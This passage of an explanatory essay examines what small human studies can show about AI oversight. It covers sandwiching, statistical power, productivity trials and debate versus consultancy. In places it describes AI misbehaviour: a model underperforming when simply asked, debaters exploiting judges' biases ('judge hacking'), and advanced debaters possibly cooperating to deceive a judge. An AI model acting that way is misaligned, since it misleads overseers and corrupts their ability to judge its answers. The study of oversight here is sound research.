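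The exclusions probably raised the measured gain too, since someone who already scores 84% has less room to improve. If the dropped MMLU participant had scored 84% again with the model's help, the average gain for all five would have been 14.6 points instead of 18.2. The gain would have disappeared only if this person had fallen to 11%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the exclusions don't change the direction of the result.

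### Which way the design pushes the result

Everyone worked with the model first and alone afterwards. Bowman and colleagues argue that this order makes the result conservative, because anything people learned from the first 100 questions would help them when they worked alone. But people also get tired or bored. Someone who has spent hours questioning an assistant may start guessing sooner when answering 100 exam questions without it, which would lower the unassisted score and inflate the gain. The experiment can't separate the effects of learning and fatigue. Fatigue would have had to lower scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY to explain the whole gain, which is hard to believe, but a drop of a few points is quite possible.

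Using different questions in each condition adds noise but doesn't bias the result. With the question spread assumed earlier, two random sets of 100 typically differ in difficulty by about 4 points. The model had answered both sets alone, so its scores could have roughly indicated which was harder.

A different schedule would have dealt with both problems. One participant would answer set A with help and then set B alone, and another would answer set B with help and then set A alone. The other two would get the same assignments but answer the unassisted set first. Four participants are just enough to cover every combination, so differences in difficulty and order would largely cancel out in the average.

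Showing people the correct answers probably raised the assisted scores, because participants could stop questioning the model in ways that had failed. Scores improved by an average of only 0.7% between the two halves of the assisted questions, but each half had only 50 questions, and chance alone could move that average by about six points in either direction. Participants may therefore have improved by several points or not at all.

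The lack of a bonus for correct answers may have had the opposite effect on MMLU. Someone who doesn't know what an easement is would gain little from trying harder alone, but could question the model for longer. A bonus might therefore have raised the assisted score more than the unassisted one. This is less clear on QuALITY, where a motivated person could also skim the story faster. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with strong incentives still couldn't answer these questions reliably after 45 seconds with the text, but their own participants had five minutes. They also say that everyone seemed to make a serious effort and sent several pages of comments and questions.

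Nobody has measured these effects separately. The exclusions and the feedback are the most likely to matter, and both probably pushed the gain up. The gain on MMLU for unselected people who never see the answers is therefore more likely to be below 18 points than above.

### What small studies miss and what they exaggerate

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Card and colleagues give the example of two chatbots, one of which 65% of all people prefer. A survey of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would find one only about 30% of the time.

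The 2022 experiment was of ordinary size for its field. Card and colleagues examined 41 papers, all from a 2019 conference on language technology, in which people had rated the output of a new system and of the best earlier one. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. They then used data from several large rating studies to simulate how well such designs detect differences between systems. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, a study with three raters and 100 items usually had enough power to detect a difference only if it was at least 0.2. Even when raters and items varied little, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings of each of 100 items.

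On the same scale, the average gains in the 2022 experiment were 0.18 and 0.28. The comparison is rough because right-or-wrong answers vary differently from ratings. But it suggests that a study of this size can detect an effect as large as the one on QuALITY and would probably miss one a quarter as large.

Tests without human raters can also be too small. WNLI, one of the language tests in GLUE, had 147 questions, and the best model in 2020 scored 94.5%. Card and colleagues estimated that a new model would need to lead by about 5.3 points to have an 80% chance of a significant result, so it would have to get practically every question right. The improvements developers had claimed on this test averaged 1.7 points.

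A study with low power can mislead even when it finds a significant effect, as Gelman and Carlin (2014) explain in *Beyond Power Calculations*. An estimate is significant only if it is at least about two standard errors from zero. If the true effect is much smaller than that, any significant estimate will exaggerate its size, and some will have the wrong sign. They call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors.

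One of their examples is a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Voters' preferences had moved little during that election campaign, so Gelman and Carlin considered even 2 points a high estimate of the true difference. If it was 2 points, a study of this design would find a significant result only 6% of the time. Of those significant results, 24% would be in the wrong direction, and on average they would overstate the size of the effect by a factor of 9.7.

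The same calculation can be applied to the MMLU vote with and without the model, where the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points:

| True gain from the model's help | Chance of a significant result | Average overstatement when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12% | 3.1 times |
| 10 points | 36% | 1.7 times |
| 18 points | 82% | 1.1 times |

The true gains in the table are assumptions. Gelman and Carlin insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study, because a statistically significant estimate from a small study is probably too large, and using it would overstate the study's power.

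Four raters and two sets of 100 questions are enough to detect a gain of 18 points, but not one of 5. To detect a 5-point gain 80% of the time, the panel would have to answer about 1,240 questions in each condition, and even that figure ignores how other raters might differ from these four. This is a serious obstacle to comparing methods of oversight, since two reasonable methods may differ by only a few points.

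Statisticians disagree about how useful these error measures are. Gelman (2016) wrote in a blog post, *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, that he would not typically use them because he doesn't want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after a study. Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that the measures don't help researchers design or interpret studies, though they may be useful for teaching.

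One alternative they recommend is the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that would count as significant. For the assisted MMLU panel, this is about 8 points against the model and about 12 against the unassisted panel. They also suggest testing against a minimum effect instead of zero. If the panel had to beat the model by at least 5 points to justify the participants' time, its observed lead of 12.4 points would not be enough to show that it did, because the interval starts at about 4. On these figures, both approaches suggest that the experiment could establish large effects but not moderate ones.

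### From one model to the next

Some people have drawn much larger conclusions from sandwiching. In a forum debate about AI alignment, one commenter argued that a well-behaved model can help people supervise a slightly stronger successor, which can then help with the one after that. One of the commenter's reasons for optimism was that "the sandwiching paper" had tested such a step, with weak humans and AIs of some expertise supervising a stronger, misaligned model, and that it had "worked wonderfully".

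This probably refers to the 2022 experiment, but the description doesn't fit it. The participants had no weaker AI to help them, only the model they were supervising. They did not train it or correct its behaviour, so there was no successor whose behaviour anyone could check. Bowman and colleagues called the model misaligned only in the sense that, when simply asked, it performed worse than it could have. Nobody had trained it to mislead its supervisors, and the participants received the correct answer after every question.

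"Wonderfully" is also too strong for the results. The assisted panel got 22 of 100 MMLU questions wrong, with an interval of 14 to 30, and gave most of those wrong answers with the highest possible confidence. Training the next model on such a panel's verdicts would reward it for many of those mistakes.

The commenter's argument depends on the step succeeding many times, with a stronger model each time. This experiment used only one model, so it can't show how much the result varies from model to model, and adding participants or questions would not change that. Even if the two tasks counted as two independent successes, the 95% interval for the success rate on such tasks would run from 16% to 100%. A direct test would have people supervise a series of increasingly capable models, with help from the previous model at each step, and measure whether people's error rate rises as the models improve.

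## Which conclusions a small study can settle

The 2022 experiment, which had eight participants, showed that people can do better with a model than the model does alone, even when the model is better than they are. A well-measured case is enough to show that this is possible. The experiment could not show what share of people can do it, because that requires a representative sample of the people in question.

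| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Can a few people settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | One well-measured case | Yes |
| A claim about everyone is false | One sound counterexample | Yes |
| A method can fail in a certain way | One observed failure | Yes, if the failure is common |
| How well a particular person does | Many trials with that person | Yes |
| How common something is | A random sample, of about 385 people for a margin of 5 points | No |
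| A failure is rare | Many independent cases without it | No |
| Which of two similar methods is better | Over 1,000 questions per method for a gap of 5 points | No |
| A system is reliable | Evidence that failures are rare in all the conditions of its use | No |

Small studies are especially unreliable for ranking similar methods. If people are right 76% of the time with one method and 74% with another, and researchers test each method on 100 different questions, the worse method will score higher about a third of the time.

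### One good case

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

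Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors. Instead, the agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except one software bug, which the researchers fixed. Two runs are enough to show that an agent can do this engineering almost without help, but not how often it would succeed.

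Skilled professionals can misjudge whether a tool makes them faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had an average of five years' experience on their projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools for each one.

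Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had forecast that the tools would reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a 20% reduction.

The slowdown is less certain than the programmers' misjudgement of it. Its interval barely excludes zero, and it widened somewhat when the researchers allowed for chance in which programmers took part. But the programmers' estimate is about five standard errors from the measured effect, so it is hard to explain their misjudgement as bad luck. The programmers reported their own working times, but on the tasks that also had screen recordings, the recordings gave nearly the same slowdown (25%, compared with 24% from the reported times).

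The participants' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they did each task only once, with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Like Anna with the perfect machine, they judged single items fairly well but got the comparison backwards.

The trial refutes the claim that experienced people can always tell whether an AI tool is helping them. It does not show what share of programmers make this mistake, or whether they would make it with today's tools.

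### How many people it takes to find a problem

If a problem affects a share *p* of people, the chance that at least one of *n* participants runs into it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (1993), Nielsen and Landauer applied this formula to tests in which people try out software, and found that a single user revealed about 31% of the problems on average. At that rate, five users would reveal 84%, which is the source of a popular rule that five users are enough. But five users have only a 23% chance of revealing a problem that affects one person in twenty. It takes 59 users to raise that chance to 95%.

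In *Beyond the Five-User Assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random groups of five from them. Some groups found 99% of the known problems and others only 55%. With groups of ten, the least successful group found 80%.

The average of 31% can also mislead when some problems are much more common than others. Suppose half the problems each affect 57% of users and the other half each affect 5%. The average is still 31%, but five users would find about 61% of the problems instead of 84%, and nearly all the problems they missed would be rare ones.

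In a software test, the researcher can usually see the user get stuck, but a rater who has believed a false claim doesn't look stuck and may be more confident than before. Bowman and colleagues could spot such cases because they had answer keys. Suppose a machine misleads 31% of raters but, without a key, researchers notice only one in five of these cases. Then *p* in the formula is about 6%, and the chance of finding the problem with five raters falls from 84% to 27%.

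Small groups are more useful for finding problems that people can report themselves. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months. The tutors reviewed students' conversations with an AI assistant for a statistics course and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

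In the first workshop, seven of the eight tutors complained that they couldn't see whether their comments had any effect. In the second, all eight did. The tutors discussed their experiences in groups, so one person's complaint could have prompted another's, and the eight complaints are not independent observations. But a developer doesn't need to know exactly how many overseers feel this way before showing them what happens to their comments.

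The tutors also found that their comments contradicted each other. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, for example how much help it should give before a student had tried the exercise. More tutors would have produced more comments but no agreed standard, so someone responsible for the course had to choose one.

Faas and colleagues say that eight people are too few for statistical tests, and they claim that their findings are transferable rather than general. They describe the work in enough detail for readers to judge whether similar problems are likely in their own setting, but they don't estimate how common the problems are among overseers. The study examined how the tutors experienced the work, so it doesn't show how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

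### Many measurements of a few people

*Small Is Beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends studies with few participants. It argues that weak measurement and weak theory cause many of the problems psychologists blame on small samples. In vision research, a few people may each complete thousands of trials. Researchers analyse each person's results separately and treat every new participant as a replication of the experiment.

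Measuring a few raters many times can reveal effects that an average hides. If a model's help raised accuracy by 20 points for half the raters and lowered it by 20 for the other half, the average gain would be zero. A large study that measured each rater only briefly might report that the help made no difference, while repeated measurements of a few raters could show large effects in opposite directions.

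The case for small studies is strongest when the process under study is much the same in everyone, as some basic processes in vision are. Skill at judging machines probably varies more from person to person. Even if all four people in a study clearly showed an effect, half of the wider population might not, and asking each person more questions would not reduce that uncertainty.

Each person also has to answer many comparable questions. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, the margin of error for a rater who scores 75% falls from about 8 points to under 3, but by then the rater may be tired or have learned from the task. The 2022 experiment had few people and, by the standards of vision research, took few measurements of each.

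*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) had exceptional participants but even fewer measurements. It studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. The researchers looked inside its network for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns they could teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They turned each one into a set of puzzles.

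Four grandmasters first tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in the same positions, and finally tried the same number of new puzzles that used the same ideas. These are their scores, converted from the published percentages:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
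| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four players improved, which the researchers took as a sign that the players had learned AlphaZero's ideas. But the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and only the first player's gain is statistically significant on its own. Chance would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. That probability is about the same for the four players' combined improvement, from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 52.

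Even if the improvement was real, its cause is uncertain. The second set of puzzles may have been easier. Players could also have scored better by learning to expect AlphaZero's unusual moves without understanding the ideas behind them, because the correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play. The researchers had allowed for this when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, training it either on positions that illustrated an idea or on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned less from the random positions. The researchers describe no such comparison for the grandmasters.

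One of the puzzles shows that a strong player can see the merit of a machine's move after missing it. The grandmaster had developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead placed it where it would provoke a pawn move, after which the bishop would retreat. After studying the continuation, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained how the pawn's advance weakened the opponent's position. The grandmaster knew that AlphaZero was stronger, but could also check the move by working through the variations.

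METR's trial shows how easily one person's result can be mistaken for a group's. The group with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor, the AI code editor that most participants used, contained only one programmer, who seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second programmer corrected their reported experience with Cursor to more than 100 hours. Adding this person's tasks to the group reduced the estimated gain to about zero.

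### When nobody fails, or nobody succeeds

Suppose none of ten raters accepts a dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. To find the upper limit, statisticians look for the rate at which a run of *n* people without a failure would happen only 5% of the time. That means solving

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a study of *n* people finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* for larger samples. For ten people, the exact limit is 26%, so the true failure rate could still be one in four. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 people without a failure, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. Three hundred answers from one rater can't replace answers from 300 raters, because someone with a blind spot will repeat the same mistake.

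The same arithmetic applies when there are no successes. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors who graded the agents' two papers gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. With no successes in two attempts, the upper limit for the agents' success rate is 78%. Kirgis and colleagues describe their results as early evidence that current models cannot answer open-ended research questions that take people weeks, but the two scores alone are very weak evidence for that.

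The records of how the agents worked are better evidence than the scores. Within ten hours, both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after weak tests, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. In another run on one of the questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget but showed many of the same weaknesses. Repeated failures with a visible cause suggest that another attempt would probably go the same way, which the scores cannot show.

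The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months answering the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and add that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Blind reviewers would have avoided some of this bias, but they might have known less about the questions.

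More reviewers might not have settled the matter either. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that existing research does not establish how many reviewers would be enough, or that a few reviewers are right when they agree.

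Each agent could also ask a second AI to review its drafts. This reviewer rejected every version over about fifteen rounds. Both papers were poor, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. In the earlier formula, this gives some information about *f*, the rate at which a rater accepts bad answers, but none about *t*, the rate for good ones. Including a few strong papers would have helped, because accepting even one would have shown that the reviewer did not reject everything.

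### When more participants would not help

METR (2026) repeated its trial with newer AI tools. It estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for programmers who returned from the original trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, but the number of participants was not the main problem.

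Some programmers declined to take part, and others kept certain tasks out of the trial. One participant in the first trial had already said they would probably not return because they didn't want to work without AI on half their tasks. If the people and tasks that benefit most from AI stay out, the trial underestimates the benefit. Recruiting a thousand more volunteers in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for this reason and concludes that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

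Asking people how much AI helps them avoids that problem, but the first trial showed that people can misjudge this. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that in March 2025 AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Around that time, the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were faster. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their estimates may be right, but a larger survey would not show whether they are. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the earlier result.

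Faas and colleagues had another problem that a larger sample would not have solved. In the ninth week, they made six changes to the tutors' system, including one to the assistant's behaviour. Seven of the eight tutors then rated their mastery of the work higher than before, and the eighth gave the same rating. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, seven improvements and no declines would be surprising. But all six changes came at once and no tutor kept the old system, so nobody can tell which change helped, or whether the ratings rose only because the tutors had gained experience.

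### An experiment on recognising a better machine

None of these studies asked people whether a machine was better at a task than they were. The experiment outlined earlier, in which people are given either a better or a worse machine and no feedback, could ask them this. It would need fewer raters if each person judged one better and one worse machine.

Each rater would first answer 100 questions alone, without learning their score. The researchers would then prepare two machines for that rater, one scoring 15 points higher than the rater and one scoring 15 points lower. A rater who scored 60% would get one machine that answered 75 of its 100 questions correctly and another that answered 45 correctly. To keep the two machines similar in style and length, the same language model would write the answers and explanations for both, arguing for a wrong answer wherever the researchers told it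 to.

Fitting the machines to each rater would avoid the exclusions that complicated the 2022 experiment. Even the participant who scored 84% on MMLU could have been given a machine that was right 99% of the time. Only people who scored above 85% would need harder questions.

For each machine, the rater would answer 100 new questions, each before seeing the machine's answer and explanation. At the end, the rater would say whether the machine had been right more often than they had, and how confident they were, from 50% to 100%. The researchers would balance the order of the machines and the sets of questions, as in the schedule suggested earlier for the 2022 experiment.

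The researchers should tell raters only that assistants vary in accuracy, because if raters knew that one machine was better than they were and the other worse, their first verdict would determine their second. The researchers should also publish their rules for excluding raters before collecting any data, and report the results with and without the excluded raters. If a rater outscores the machine that was supposed to be better, the researchers should use the actual scores to judge which verdict was correct.

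Someone who calls both machines better may simply trust machines, and someone who calls neither better may be making Anna's mistake. To find out whether raters can tell the machines apart, the researchers would count those who call only the stronger machine better and those who call only the weaker one better, then compare the two counts with McNemar's test, described earlier. The confidence levels would show whether people who feel sure of their verdict are right more often than people who are guessing.

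The number of raters needed depends on how well they can tell whether a machine has surpassed them. Suppose 80% correctly say that the better machine surpasses them, 30% wrongly say this of the worse one, and each person's two verdicts are independent. An experiment with eight raters would find a significant difference only about 19% of the time, and one with 20 raters about 80% of the time. If the shares were 60% and 40%, it would take about 100 raters to find a significant difference 80% of the time.

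If nearly all eight raters got both verdicts right, the study could therefore show that people are good at recognising a better machine. A less clear result would not show that people are bad at it, because a study with eight raters would usually fail to detect even a considerable ability.

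## Whether debate and other aids make raters' verdicts reliable

A rater who cannot judge an answer alone may be able to do so with a machine's help. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people got this help by chatting with the model they were supervising. Researchers have also tested three more structured aids: consultancy, critique and debate. All three leave the verdict to the rater, whom researchers usually call the judge, but change what the judge reads before deciding.

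### How each aid should help

In consultancy, a single model (the consultant) argues for an answer the researchers assign it, and the judge can question it before deciding. In most studies, half the assigned answers are wrong, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time. The judge hears only one side, as in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Good questions may expose a weak argument, but nothing else limits *f*, the rate at which raters accept wrong answers. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate.

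In critique, a model answers and then the same model or another one lists flaws in the answer. This should lower *f*, the rate at which raters accept wrong answers, because confirming an error is easier than noticing it. But a critic can also find fault with right answers, which lowers *t*, the rate at which raters accept them. Whether critiques help overall therefore depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose they lower *f* by 20 points and *t* by 5. If the machine is right 70% of the time, the share of correct verdicts rises by 2.5 points (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 5). If it is right 95% of the time, the share falls by 3.75 points.

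In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to the same question. They reply to each other, usually for a few rounds, and a judge then picks an answer. In training, the developer would reward the winner. Irving and his colleagues assume that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the debater with the right answer wins more often, and training pushes models towards honest arguments.

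*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two debaters disagreed about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or had only paid for research that led nowhere. One pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A judge who knows nothing about aviation policy may still remember Concorde, which is enough to decide between the two.

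Debate should reduce both kinds of error. An opponent can show the judge what is wrong with a persuasive answer, and a defender can explain a right answer that the judge finds strange. Such an explanation might have helped Anna with the perfect machine. But debaters may learn to exploit the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) adds that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that one side of a question may be easier to argue whether or not it is true.

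### Early experiments with people

Saunders and colleagues reported in 2022 that model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, according to Zhang and colleagues. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that critiques make verdicts more accurate. Good answers have flaws too, so a rater can find more flaws without judging better. Zhang and colleagues also describe a 2020 study in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

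The first debate experiments found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used stories from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues also used. No AI system took part. Fourteen experienced writers read the stories and argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations as evidence. Then 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They worked under three conditions in turn: with the story alone, with the quotations added, and with both quotations and arguments added. Three workers judged each question.

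The workers did best with the quotations and no arguments, and worst with the story alone. The published data cover 1,472 questions, which should have been enough to show a benefit of more than a few points from the arguments. A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, which was reasonable because one of each pair defended a wrong answer. The workers could check a quotation against the story, and such checking was also the most reliable method that participants found in the 2022 experiment.

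One possible explanation was that the two arguments ignored each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore had professional writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot test, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. They could also abstain. At first the bonus scheme made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. These are the final verdicts, in percent:

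| What the judges saw | Abstain if less sure than | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 60% | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| The same, with arguments and rebuttals | 75% | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

The differences between judging with and without arguments were not statistically significant, but a sample of sixteen judges is too small to rule out a slight benefit. If the effect of the arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin of error would be about 4 points. The study could then easily have missed a benefit of one or two points, though probably not one of ten.

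### Why hiding the text matters

Later experiments had better results. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used a similar setup with language models as debaters. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in that study benefited substantially, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results.

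Hiding the text leaves more room for improvement, because a judge who has never seen the story starts near chance. Judges in the two-turn experiment had the story and relevant quotations, and already gave more than four right answers for every wrong one without arguments. When the text is hidden, judges also get information about the story from the debate, as well as arguments. If one debater quotes a misleading line, the other can quote the line that follows it. A lone consultant has no reason to add that second line, and Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

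The two studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges do better with arguments than without them, while Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposing advocates than with one who argues for the wrong answer half the time (consultancy). Judges can do better with debate than with consultancy and still do no better than they would without any arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used only language models as judges, found that debate beat consultancy but offered little benefit over letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

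Hiding a text from the judge also makes the experiment less like the problem that worries developers most, because the judge lacks only access to the story and could settle the question by reading it. Rahman and colleagues (2025) moved closer to that problem by using factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people already had opinions. They grouped human judges by whether their prior beliefs were mainstream or sceptical and found, as the earlier studies had, that debate did better than consultancy. Their topics were familiar to the public, whereas Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar ones.

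### People judging Claude Opus 4.5

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. The debaters had no hidden text and argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn.

Each participant judged one case. They first said which of two general statements about the topic they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between the two specific statements, gave their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate or questioned the consultant, and answered again. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507. They dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too fast, and removed some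 at random to balance the number of people holding each general belief.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, then the same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
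| Debate, then discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The last two group sizes follow from the published percentages. The five groups add up to 493, and the paper doesn't account for the other 14 people in its total of 507.

The main result comes from the 92 people in the second row. After the debate, 19 of them changed from a wrong answer to the right one and four changed the other way, a net gain of 15 people, or 16.3 percentage points. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. But the final score of 57.6% has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, so on its own it does not show that people do better than guessing after reading a debate. The gain looks large partly because this group started low, at 41.3%.

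Including the two discussion groups gives a better estimate of the gain from reading a debate, because their members also read one and answered alone before the discussion began. Across all three groups, the score for 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with an interval of 5 to 16. This gain is smaller than the published one but much more certain, and the interval for the final score, 53% to 64%, now excludes the score expected from guessing.

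The clearest evidence that debate helped in a way consultancy did not is that people who started out wrong switched more often than people who started out right. Of the 167 people who were wrong before the debate, 35% switched, compared with 16% of the 157 who were right. If the debates had merely unsettled people, the two rates would have been about the same, as they were in consultancy, where 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right switched. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73, the largest rise in any single-judge condition, while accuracy fell slightly. Its judges were as easy to mislead as to correct, like the people whom Hackenburg and colleagues exposed to a single persuasive AI system.

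It is less certain that debate is better than consultancy for human judges. Carro and colleagues report a significant gain with debate and no significant gain with consultancy, but they do not report a direct test of the difference. The gain in the debate group of 92 was 18.8 points larger than in consultancy, with an interval of about 2 to 36. For all 324 people who read a debate on their own question, the gain was 12.7 points larger than in consultancy, with an interval of −3 to 28. Only 80 people took part in consultancy, so adding more debate judges hardly narrows the interval. Average pay also differed, at £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate group, which may have affected how carefully people read.

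After talking to each other for three to ten minutes, people were no more accurate than before, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Voting worked better than discussion. The researchers took 216 people who had read the same debates and sorted them into 72 groups of three. Majority votes were right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it, and votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a pool of individual judges, just over a quarter were at least 85% confident after the debate, and they were right 75% of the time, so confidence was a useful but imperfect signal for a supervisor.

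Even the best of these figures is lower than people would have reached by copying the answers of any one of eight AI models. Without reading any debate, the five commercial models that served as judges answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly, and three small open models answered 68% to 74%. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can assume that the model's own answer is honest. In ordinary cases, people who rely on a debate can be considerably less accurate than if they had copied a model's answer.

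### Whether the benefit carries over

In the third condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced them that supersonic airliners existed, they should choose the commercial flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The *p*-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect, was 1.0.

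The value of 1.0 comes from a correction for multiple tests. If a researcher runs ten independent tests of effects that don't exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Carro and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. It then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match, and reduces anything above 1 to 1. For the 92 people in the main debate group, an uncorrected value of roughly 0.003 became 0.028 and stayed significant.

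For the related questions, the uncorrected p-value is about 0.14, so a score this far from 50% would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The correction raised it to 1.0, the maximum. The test therefore provides no significant evidence of an effect, but it does not rule one out.

The confidence interval is more informative. It puts the score on the related questions between 49% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%, so the benefit could be zero or as large as the gain on the original questions. Carro and colleagues also take the two groups' similar final accuracy (57.6% and 58.4%) as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, and they started nine points apart. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the benefit carries over.

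The questions also have a problem that a larger sample would not fix. In all ten topics, the true general statement credits scientists with success or progress, and the false one denies it. If a debate only made people more willing to believe in new technology, their scores on the original and related questions would rise even though they had not become better judges. Adding topics on which the sceptic is right would separate this effect from better judgement. No outside experts checked the statements, either. The researchers count as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ.

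### When the judge is another model

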